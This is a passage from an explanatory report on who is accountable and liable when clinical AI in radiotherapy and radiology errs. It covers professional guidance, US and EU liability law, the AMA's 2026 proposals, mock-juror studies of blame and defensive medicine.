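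The IAEA warns about using a tool in a different population, so a physicist who followed this guidance in the invented case would have asked whether the hospital's patients differed from those in the training data. But according to an editorial note, the publication does not address anyone's responsibility, "legal or otherwise", for what they do or fail to do. A court could treat the list as evidence of what competent physicists do, but the list does not determine who is liable.

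In its *Position Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiation Oncology* (2024), Ireland's National Cancer Control Programme (NCCP) gives the clinical team "ultimate responsibility" for each patient. This does not identify a specific person, and the NCCP acknowledges that with some tools it may be unclear who makes the final decision. It asks departments to establish this clearly. It also calls for audits before and after an AI system comes into use, and for adequate redress when the system has unjust or adverse effects.

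British law requires individual accountability in radiotherapy, as Langmack and Lane point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiotherapy*, their 2024 advice note for the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 give duties to the employer, the referrer, the practitioner who justifies the exposure and the operators who carry out practical tasks, and software cannot take on any of these roles.

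Langmack and Lane want AI to support operators, not replace them, for the foreseeable future. They also want regulators, professional bodies and manufacturers to agree on who is accountable for a system's development, testing, training and outputs. They add that staff can be accountable for the software's output only if they can still do the work themselves. The Royal College of Radiologists has already assigned overall responsibility for contours to whoever approves them.

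In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards also emphasized physicians in its guidelines. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that the degree of emphasis was surprising. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly, and also pointed to developers.

### Does approval give enough control?

The usual argument for holding the oncologist accountable is that they have control, because nothing reaches the patient without their approval. Control includes the power to detect errors, and a person who could have detected an error but let it through should answer for the harm.

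The oncologist can stop an output by refusing to approve it, but the authority to sign does not help them tell which outputs are wrong. The physicians in the Essen experiment, for example, could change the target contours freely and still left most of the error in place. The oncologist in the invented case could see the scarring on the scan but had no way of knowing about the gap in the training data.

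How much blame a reviewer deserves depends partly on how many errors a competent reviewer can be expected to find. If competent physicists find only about two thirds of the errors in treatment plans, as the Houston group did without a checklist, missing an error is not enough to show carelessness. But a physicist who signs without opening the plan is careless even if the plan has no errors.

Defenders of the control argument can reasonably reply that the oncologist could have avoided the error without finding it, by declining to rely on a recommendation they could not verify and prescribing the usual 60 Gy. This reply works when the tool is optional and there is an accepted alternative. It is weaker if the hospital requires staff to use the tool, or if the service depends on it, as online adaptive radiotherapy does.

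A narrower version of the argument is defensible. Approvers are accountable for errors that a competent reviewer with the same time, information and training would have caught, and for relying on a tool without good reason. Whoever decided how much time, information and training approvers got should be accountable for much of the rest.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, took a similar position in October 2026. Under its governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks, providers should decide who is accountable by looking at who has authority and control, who knows about the risks and who is in a position to avert or limit harm, according to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. In the lung case, the oncologist had the authority to choose the dose, and the manufacturer knew the risks.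 The hospital could have prevented the harm most easily, with a one-line rule excluding patients with scarred lungs.

*Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post from the technology company Cognizant, argues that it is difficult to hold clinicians accountable for defects deep in a system unless they can see how confident the system is. A confidence figure might not have helped here, because a model trained on almost no scans of scarred lungs can still report very high confidence when it analyses them.

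### Too much blame, or nobody to blame

Approvers may take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented, a worry that Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

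A partly comparable case in radiotherapy involved conventional planning software. At the National Oncology Institute in Panama in 2000 and 2001, physicists entered the shapes of shielding blocks in a way the planning program was not designed to handle. The program accepted the data without a warning and calculated treatment times that were far too long. Twenty-eight patients received overdoses, and several died. A Panamanian court later convicted two of the physicists of involuntary manslaughter. They bore some responsibility, because a hand calculation of the treatment times would have exposed the error, but the prison sentences went to the people who worked most directly with the software.

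Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) argue in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, published in JAMA Health Forum, that physicians who use medical AI are expected to have superhuman judgement. Hospitals introduce AI to make physicians' work easier, but physicians then have to judge, case by case, when to follow it and when to overrule it. Either mistake can harm a patient, and the physician may be held responsible in both cases. Patil and colleagues want healthcare organisations to provide more support, for example through training and standard procedures.

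The argument is convincing for tools like the one in the lung case, where the physician lacks the information to judge well, but weaker for a contour that is obviously in the wrong place. Doctors have always had to decide when to trust an imperfect laboratory test or a colleague's opinion, and nobody considers that superhuman, but they usually know more about how those sources fail than about how an AI tool does.

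An opposite worry is that nobody will deserve the blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that people are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict. He concluded that when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible.

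Much of this gap closes once we consider the decision to sell or use the tool. A manufacturer cannot predict which patient will receive a bad recommendation, but it can measure how often the tool fails and in which patients. If it sells the tool without measuring this, or without sharing the results, it can be held accountable for that choice. A gap may remain if everyone tested carefully and the tool failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. The harmed patient would still need treatment and money, which is a good reason not to make compensation depend on finding someone to blame.

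#### One person to answer

Dividing responsibility among four parties can leave an injured patient with nobody who will answer her questions. The hospital may refer her to the manufacturer, the manufacturer may point out that a doctor approved the dose, and the doctor may say that the hospital chose the software. She needs someone who will tell her what happened. An approver who knows they will have to give that explanation also has a reason to check the output carefully before signing.

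Physicians' own representatives seem to accept that physicians remain accountable when they use AI. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one panellist said physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and demanded that developers disclose exactly what their tools can and cannot do. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reported that a framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society also keeps physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals.

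The patient's one contact need not take all the blame or pay all the compensation. England already partly separates explaining harm from being liable for it. Hospitals there must by law tell patients about serious harm and apologise, and an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The oncologist could explain to the woman what happened while the hospital and the manufacturer argued about who should pay.

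### Liability in the United States

Most American claims over medical injuries are for negligence. The patient must prove that the clinician owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury for which a court can award damages. The standard of care is roughly what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. Juries usually learn the standard from expert witnesses.

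The patient must normally show that the breach more likely than not caused her injury. In the invented case, the figures give a probability of only 33%, so she could lose even if the oncologist was plainly careless. On such figures alone, the probability would exceed 50% only if the higher dose more than doubled her risk. Some states soften this rule by compensating patients for losing a chance of a better outcome.

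#### Following or rejecting the advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyses how negligence law would treat AI advice. The table applies its reasoning to the lung case, and assumes that 60 Gy is the standard dose for patients like this one and that she was harmed because the dose she received was wrong for her.

| Tool recommends | Oncologist prescribes | Likely liability for the oncologist |
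|---|---|---|
| 60 Gy | 60 Gy | No |
| 66 Gy | 66 Gy | Yes |
| 60 Gy | 66 Gy | Yes |
| 66 Gy | 60 Gy | No |

Whether an oncologist is liable depends on the dose given, not on the tool's advice. Price and colleagues point out that the safest course is therefore to follow AI only when it confirms what the oncologist would have done anyway. That would waste much of the benefit of a tool meant to find patients who need unusual treatment.

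The pattern is less clear when guidelines allow a range of doses, because neither 60 nor 66 Gy would then be negligent in itself. It could also change if most oncologists come to use a dose tool and trials show that it helps patients, because experts may then testify that ignoring the tool falls below the standard of care. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that real juries may not follow the table anyway.

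#### Hospitals

A hospital normally has to pay for the negligence of its employees. Many American physicians are independent contractors, which gives the hospital a possible defence, though courts sometimes reject it if the patient reasonably believed the hospital employed the physician.

A hospital can also be liable for its own failings. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that hospitals must maintain safe and adequate equipment, choose competent physicians, oversee those who practise there and enforce adequate rules. A patient could use the same reasoning against a hospital that introduced a dose tool without proper testing or limits on its use. This claim fits the lung case well, because the hospital's mistake did not depend on anything that happened in the clinic that day.

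#### Manufacturers

Product liability allows a patient to claim against a manufacturer for a defective design or an inadequate warning. The missing information about scarred lungs looks like a clear failure to warn. Law360 reports that Cohen acknowledged "some obstacles" to suing AI developers, and there are several in American law:

- **Software may not count as a product.** Courts have often treated it as a service or as information. This is changing. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead after a teenager's suicide.
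- **The warning goes to the doctor.** Under the learned intermediary rule, a device maker generally has to warn the physician and not the patient. A sentence deep in the manual might therefore be enough.
- **Federal approval can block state claims.** In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most such claims against devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Most AI devices reach the market through an easier route, which requires them to be substantially equivalent to an existing device, and claims against those usually remain possible.
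- **A design defect is hard to prove.** In many states the patient needs to show that a safer design was feasible, which may require expensive experts and access to the company's data.

American courts do not yet appear to have decided a leading case on AI that reads scans or plans radiotherapy. Lawsuits over the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, were settled, so they set little legal precedent.

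The closest decision on screening software is from Alabama, where the family of a man who died sued over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, 2023). The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The patient had no part in writing that agreement. If other courts follow this approach, a manufacturer could use human review as a defence even if the reviewer could detect very little.

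Other courts may be moving in a different direction. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. Hilbert was describing AI generally, but in medicine, unlike most other uses, there is a licensed professional between the software and the patient.

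### Liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. According to Cognizant, companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers. A hospital that develops a neural network for its own use may also count as one, even though the AI Act may exempt that network from its high-risk rules.

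Liability under the directive does not require fault. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. An AI dose tool might well fail this test if it gives no warning when used on kinds of patients who were very rare in its training data.

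A doctor's approval does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If a defect and another person's mistake together caused the injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to her and can try to recover some of the money from the other person. A contract cannot exclude this liability either. A licence like the one in Alabama would therefore be a much weaker defence in Europe.

#### Disclosure and proof

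A patient can rarely inspect the software that injured her, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. In the lung case, that evidence could include the make-up of the training data and any internal tests on patients with scarring.

Second, courts must presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove. They presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They presume causation if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect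 or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would help the woman in the invented case establish a defect. Proving causation would still be difficult, because the manufacturer would use the 33% figure to argue that she would probably have developed pneumonitis anyway. Disclosure also covers only evidence that still exists, which may not include the tool's logs.

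The new time limits suit radiotherapy better than the old ones did. A patient has three years to claim once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. She must also claim within ten years of the product going on the market or into service, but this limit is now 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, as some radiation damage does.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. It cannot avoid liability for a defect that arose later from its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

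#### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the directive itself against a private company. Products already on the market by the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A patient injured in 2027 by a tool sold in 2025 may therefore not benefit from the reform.

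The new rules also do not cover ordinary claims against doctors and hospitals for poor care. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. Under it, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and would in some cases have presumed a link between a person's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

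EU law now gives patients more help with claims against the manufacturer than with claims against the hospital or the oncologist. This helps the patient in the original lung case, where the tool was defective. If the oncologist had instead overridden sound advice from the tool, the product directive would not help her, and her claim would depend entirely on her country's negligence law.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

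In the American Medical Association's annual survey (AMA, 2026), American physicians ranked clear liability rules above other regulatory measures that would build trust in AI tools. The survey found that 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

In late October the American Medical Association published a framework that divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also criticized vendor indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's legal costs, so a hospital could pay for a fault in the vendor's software. The association argued that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI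 vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a more ambitious policy on 9 November 2026. The association will lobby for federal and state laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under the policy, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for the resulting errors.

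The policy also calls for protecting physicians who choose not to use a tool or who decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

The case for the policy is strongest when a physician cannot check what the software did. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. Protecting refusals could also reduce unnecessary care by easing the fear of legal consequences that two radiologists expressed in the Munich aneurysm study.

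#### Objections

Broad protection from liability for clinicians who use an AI tool as intended would weaken one of their reasons to review its output carefully. Intended use normally includes that review, so an oncologist who approved 66 Gy without looking at the scan should not be protected. But a patient would find it hard to prove from an approval signature that the review was a formality.

The policy also fits awkwardly with the AMA's other positions. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reported that the AMA adopted policies in June 2026 to keep AI under physician oversight, and that its chief executive called for "meaningful physician oversight" in every case. It is hard to argue both that patients are safer because a physician makes the final decision and that the physician should not answer for it. The AMA could reasonably reply that physicians should answer for their own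 judgement but not for hidden defects in the AI, though a law would have to draw that distinction carefully.

The most serious objection to protecting physicians from liability is that some patients could lose their only realistic claim. A well-designed and honestly described AI tool can still give bad advice about a particular patient, so its manufacturer may not be liable. If the physician is protected too, the patient may have nobody to claim against unless the hospital was also at fault. Compulsory insurance for AI companies would not help, because an insurer pays only if the company is liable. The same problem would arise if an oncologist carelessly rejected sound advice and the law protected every refusal. A narrower law could say that rejecting AI advice is not negligent in itself, which would leave the patient free to argue that the oncologist's choice of dose was negligent.

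Companies and hospitals have their own interests in who bears the burden of monitoring AI. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, Bettelheim reports, because hospitals have difficulty identifying flaws in a black box. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. If the FDA does what AdvaMed wants, manufacturers may collect less of the evidence that physicians and patients would need to show that a tool was defective.

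New Zealand avoids part of this dispute by compensating people for treatment injuries through a public scheme, regardless of fault. Complaints about a clinician's conduct go through a separate process. But the patient still has to show that treatment caused the injury, and the scheme excludes ordinary consequences of treatment. A claim for pneumonitis after lung radiotherapy could fail on either point.

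## How jurors and the public assign blame

In American malpractice trials, where compensation depends on fault, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was careless, and jurors may not reason as legal scholars expect. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that few legal precedents exist. Most disputes end out of public view. In England, the body that handles claims against the health service kept 84% of them out of formal court proceedings in 2025/26, according to Solicitors Journal's *NHS Resolution faces rising clinical claims*.

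Researchers invent a case, write several versions that differ in one or two details, and randomly assign members of the public to judge one version each. These judgments matter even for claims that settle, because both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

The method is good for measuring how much a single detail changes people's judgement, but it is a poor guide to how often real doctors would lose in court. Participants read a short text online and answer alone, whereas real jurors sit through a trial and then argue about it together. The text also states that the patient was harmed, and sometimes that the doctor's decision caused the harm, which may be the hardest thing to prove in a real case. The difference between two versions of the text is therefore more informative than the percentage for either one alone.

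Findings from mock jurors also apply mainly to American trials. In England, judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury, and German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

### Rejecting advice about a dose

The first experiment of this kind, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), tested Price, Gerke and Cohen's legal analysis that a doctor is safest giving standard care whatever the software recommends. American adults considered a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the woman was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

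Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants in 2023 and added German adults and German physicians. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI had recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
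|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, having the AI's support raised the physician's score by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A physician who gave five times the usual dose on the software's advice therefore scored slightly better than one who rejected that advice and kept to standard care. The experiment included no expert testimony, which in a real trial would probably have addressed the fivefold dose.

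Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern held up three years later. But among the new American participants, the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so it is unclear whether public attitudes changed. In the later study, both Americans and Germans rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice as about equally reasonable.

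The German physicians' views matter because courts there would ask people like them for an expert opinion. They were more lenient than the public, and they rated an unusual dose as highly as a standard one if the AI had recommended it. But there were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals, and few are likely to have the experience of a court-appointed expert.

### A flag the radiologist dismissed

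The dose experiments concern advice that nobody can check immediately. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied a more familiar situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan.

One group of 652 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, which led to irreversible damage. Another group of 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, which led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One version involved no AI. In two, the AI also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the AI flagged it.

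For each of the two outcomes with AI, one version also stated an error rate. The false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the software that contain the abnormality, was 1%. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged scans that are false alarms, was 50%. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who said no and so sided with the patient.

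| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate stated | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% false discovery rate stated | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with using no AI, jurors' support for the radiologist fell by about 17 percentage points in the brain case and 13 in the lung case when the AI correctly flagged an abnormality the radiologist had missed. When the AI missed it too, support did not rise significantly in either case. Using AI could weaken the radiologist's defence, but it helped only when jurors also learned how rarely the software missed abnormalities.

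Some of this extra blame is fair. A radiologist who received a correct warning had more information than one who worked alone, and a competent colleague with the same warning might have looked again and seen the bleed. But participants judged the radiologist knowing that the flag was correct. At the time, the radiologist did not know this, and the flag may have looked exactly like dozens of earlier false alarms.

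#### What the error rates did

In the brain case, stating the false discovery rate eliminated the penalty for dismissing the flag. In the lung case, the share siding with the patient's family fell by only 6 percentage points, which could be chance with roughly 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that people may have reacted differently to the severity of the two outcomes.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein explains the result by saying that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes. This is probably part of the reason. But an error rate of 1% among the scans it clears also makes the software look very reliable, so jurors who were told this figure may have concluded that a bleed the software also missed was hard to see.

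The 50% figure is a weaker excuse than jurors seem to have thought, because it means that half the flags are right. When a doctor is waiting for the scan result before giving a drug that can make a bleed worse, a warning that is right half the time is a strong reason to look very carefully. Whether the radiologist did so is more relevant than the error rate and cannot be determined from it.

### One reading or two

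In March 2026, Bernstein's team reported in *Nature Health* that jurors also care about the order of work. They used the brain bleed case again, and the software flagged the bleed each time. The 50-year-old patient had signs of a stroke, and the treating physician wanted to rule out bleeding before giving a clot-dissolving drug.

In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it, and reported no bleed. In the other, the same radiologist read the scan without AI, then read it again with the flag, and reported no bleed both times. The second version differs from double reading in breast screening, where two people read the same images.

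*AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (American Journal of Managed Care, 2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. These counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference. The 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so an unaided first reading seems to have removed most of the penalty.

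In both versions the radiologist had the same warning, made the same mistake and caused the same injury, so jurors were responding to the process. That is consistent with the legal test, which depends on how carefully the radiologist worked, not on whether the answer was right. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, a single reading may look to jurors like passive deference to the machine. That explanation seems odd here, since the radiologist had overruled the machine. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more effort than one.

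The study did not test a case in which the software also missed the bleed. In that case, reading the scan twice might help the radiologist's defence, or it might make jurors wonder how anyone could miss the same bleed twice.

### Blame on the hospital and on the software

Patients also blame institutions. In the first of two studies published in npj Digital Public Health in 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was involved.

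The second study compared ways of working with AI, which Cambridge Judge Business School describes as follows. In autonomous collaboration, the software does the main task and the physician has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the software produces an output first and the physician reviews it or builds on it. In interactive collaboration, the physician makes an independent assessment and actively incorporates the software's input. People blamed the hospital significantly less when the collaboration was interactive, and were less likely to say they would complain.

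Ordinary contour review in radiotherapy is sequential. If the result carries over to radiotherapy, the public may give a hospital less credit for this review than for an independent assessment, even when a clinician checks every slice.

The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is reasonable advice if physicians form their own view, but a hospital whose physicians mostly approve drafts would be avoiding complaints by misdescribing the care.

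People sometimes blame the software itself, which cannot pay compensation or appear in court. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a weight-loss plan. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told all the jurors that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

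In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, part of the AI's share of the blame went to the person who had used it or to the victim, rather than all of it going to the company that deployed it. None of the cases involved a clinician. But in a hospital, the user is the radiologist or oncologist, and a patient in a scanner has rarely done anything to attract blame, so the clinician may well receive more of the blame that jurors would have put on the software. This would be one way for jurors to create the "moral crumple zone".

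### Why a cautious radiologist orders more tests

Suppose a radiologist is confident that 1,000 AI flags are false alarms, and is right about 990 of them. Dismissing those 990 spares patients further tests, but nobody thanks the radiologist for it. The other ten patients have a disease that the radiologist missed, and their lawyers have a record showing that the software found it. If the radiologist instead orders a follow-up test for all 1,000 patients, he or she avoids the ten lawsuits, but 990 patients have unnecessary tests.

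Tests ordered mainly to protect the doctor are called defensive medicine. A simple rule shows how the experiments bear on it. A radiologist thinking only of legal risk would order the test if

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the disease is present, q is the chance of losing the lawsuit if the radiologist misses it, L is what losing would cost the radiologist, and c is what ordering the test costs the radiologist. For simplicity, every missed disease leads to a trial.

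Suppose the radiologist's cut-off without AI is a 2% chance of disease, and take q from the mock jurors' votes in the brain case. A correct AI flag raises q from 56.3% to 72.9%, so the cut-off falls to 2% × 56.3/72.9, or about 1.5%. In breast screening, where 2% is the threshold between a six-month follow-up and a biopsy, a shift like that would send some women for unnecessary biopsies.

The jurors' penalty changes the cut-off only moderately. A larger problem is that c is very small, because the radiologist does not pay for the test or undergo it. That was true long before AI, but AI adds a large number of flags and a permanent record of each one the radiologist dismissed. The record may also make patients more likely to sue.

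The same rule suggests that AI could reduce defensive testing when the radiologist and the software both read a scan as normal. If jurors know the software's false omission rate, q falls to 34% in these cases and the cut-off rises to about 3.3%. Most screening images fall into this group, so a radiologist who was confident that jurors would hear the false omission rate might order fewer tests overall.

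#### Is it happening?

There is little evidence that AI leads to more defensive testing. Sánchez calls the claim an untested hypothesis that follows from liability law. In interviews reported in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), several physicians described defensive habits that they linked to legal risk, such as consulting another specialty before prescribing. One worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation might affect their liability. Two of the radiologists in the Munich aneurysm study expected to follow up marks they did not believe. This evidence is about what doctors feel or would do, rather than how many tests they order.

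Recall rates offer indirect evidence of whether radiologists who use AI practise defensively. American general radiologists recalled more women when they used an AI workflow, but a larger share of the recalled women had cancer, which is hard to explain by defensive recalls alone. In the interim analysis of the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Sweden compensates injured patients largely through insurance that does not require proof of negligence, so its radiologists have less reason to practise defensively than American ones.

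A repeat scan that finds a brain bleed in one patient out of 100 may be well worth doing. A lung biopsy at the same odds is harder to justify because the needle can collapse the lung. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that extra scans and exams raise costs and make patients anxious.

Legal pressure can also discourage careful review. *Explainability matters* (2025) observes that following the machine's recommendation appears safer from a purely legal perspective. A radiologist who defers to the software for that reason adds nothing to it and will follow its false alarms too. But according to Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, calls the position a bind because a clinician who follows bad advice can also become the obvious target for a claim.

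### Error rates, second readings and legal protection

Telling jurors the software's error rates is the easiest remedy, and it takes none of the radiologist's time. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both of Bernstein's experiments, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple figures such as the false positive rate can strongly influence how jurors see liability.

However, the figure has to describe the software as the hospital used it. The 1% and 50% in the experiment came from an invented case. In Aberdeen, fewer than 1% of the software's extra flags led readers to a cancer, so most dismissals there were probably correct. A hospital that had never measured its own rates would have to rely on the manufacturer's, and the patient's lawyer could fairly ask whether those applied to patients like their client.

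A law could instead protect doctors who decline to follow AI advice, as the American Medical Association proposed in November 2026. This would reduce the pressure to order a test after every flag, but the objections to such protection described earlier would apply. Less drastically, radiologists could record why they dismissed a flag, for example that the bright spot was a calcification already visible two years ago. A jury could then judge the reason. Busy radiologists may resist, and a stock phrase pasted into every report would give the jury no evidence of their reasoning.

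Reading each scan twice had about as large an effect on mock jurors as stating the false discovery rate did in the brain case, but it takes more of the radiologist's time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between longer reading time and lower liability that each practice has to weigh for itself. A hospital that bought the software to read more scans with the same staff would lose much of that benefit if its radiologists read each scan twice.

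Reading the scan before seeing the software's result might be worth the time if it also made radiologists more accurate, but neither experiment measured accuracy. Bernstein's team expects an improvement on theoretical grounds, because a radiologist who has already formed an opinion should be harder to mislead. This is plausible when the software is wrong, but in the invented case the software was right and the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist who has just concluded that there is no bleed may anchor on that conclusion and dismiss a correct flag more readily than one who saw the flag from the start. Jurors were more forgiving of reading the scan first, even though it could have made the error more likely in this case.

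Researchers could settle the question by having radiologists read the same scans under both arrangements, some with correct AI output and some with wrong output, and counting the errors of each kind. Until then, a hospital that adopts two readings can at least make sure that the first is independent by hiding the AI output until the radiologist has entered an opinion. If the system also records that opinion and the time spent on the scan, a court could see whether the first reading was only a five-second glance.
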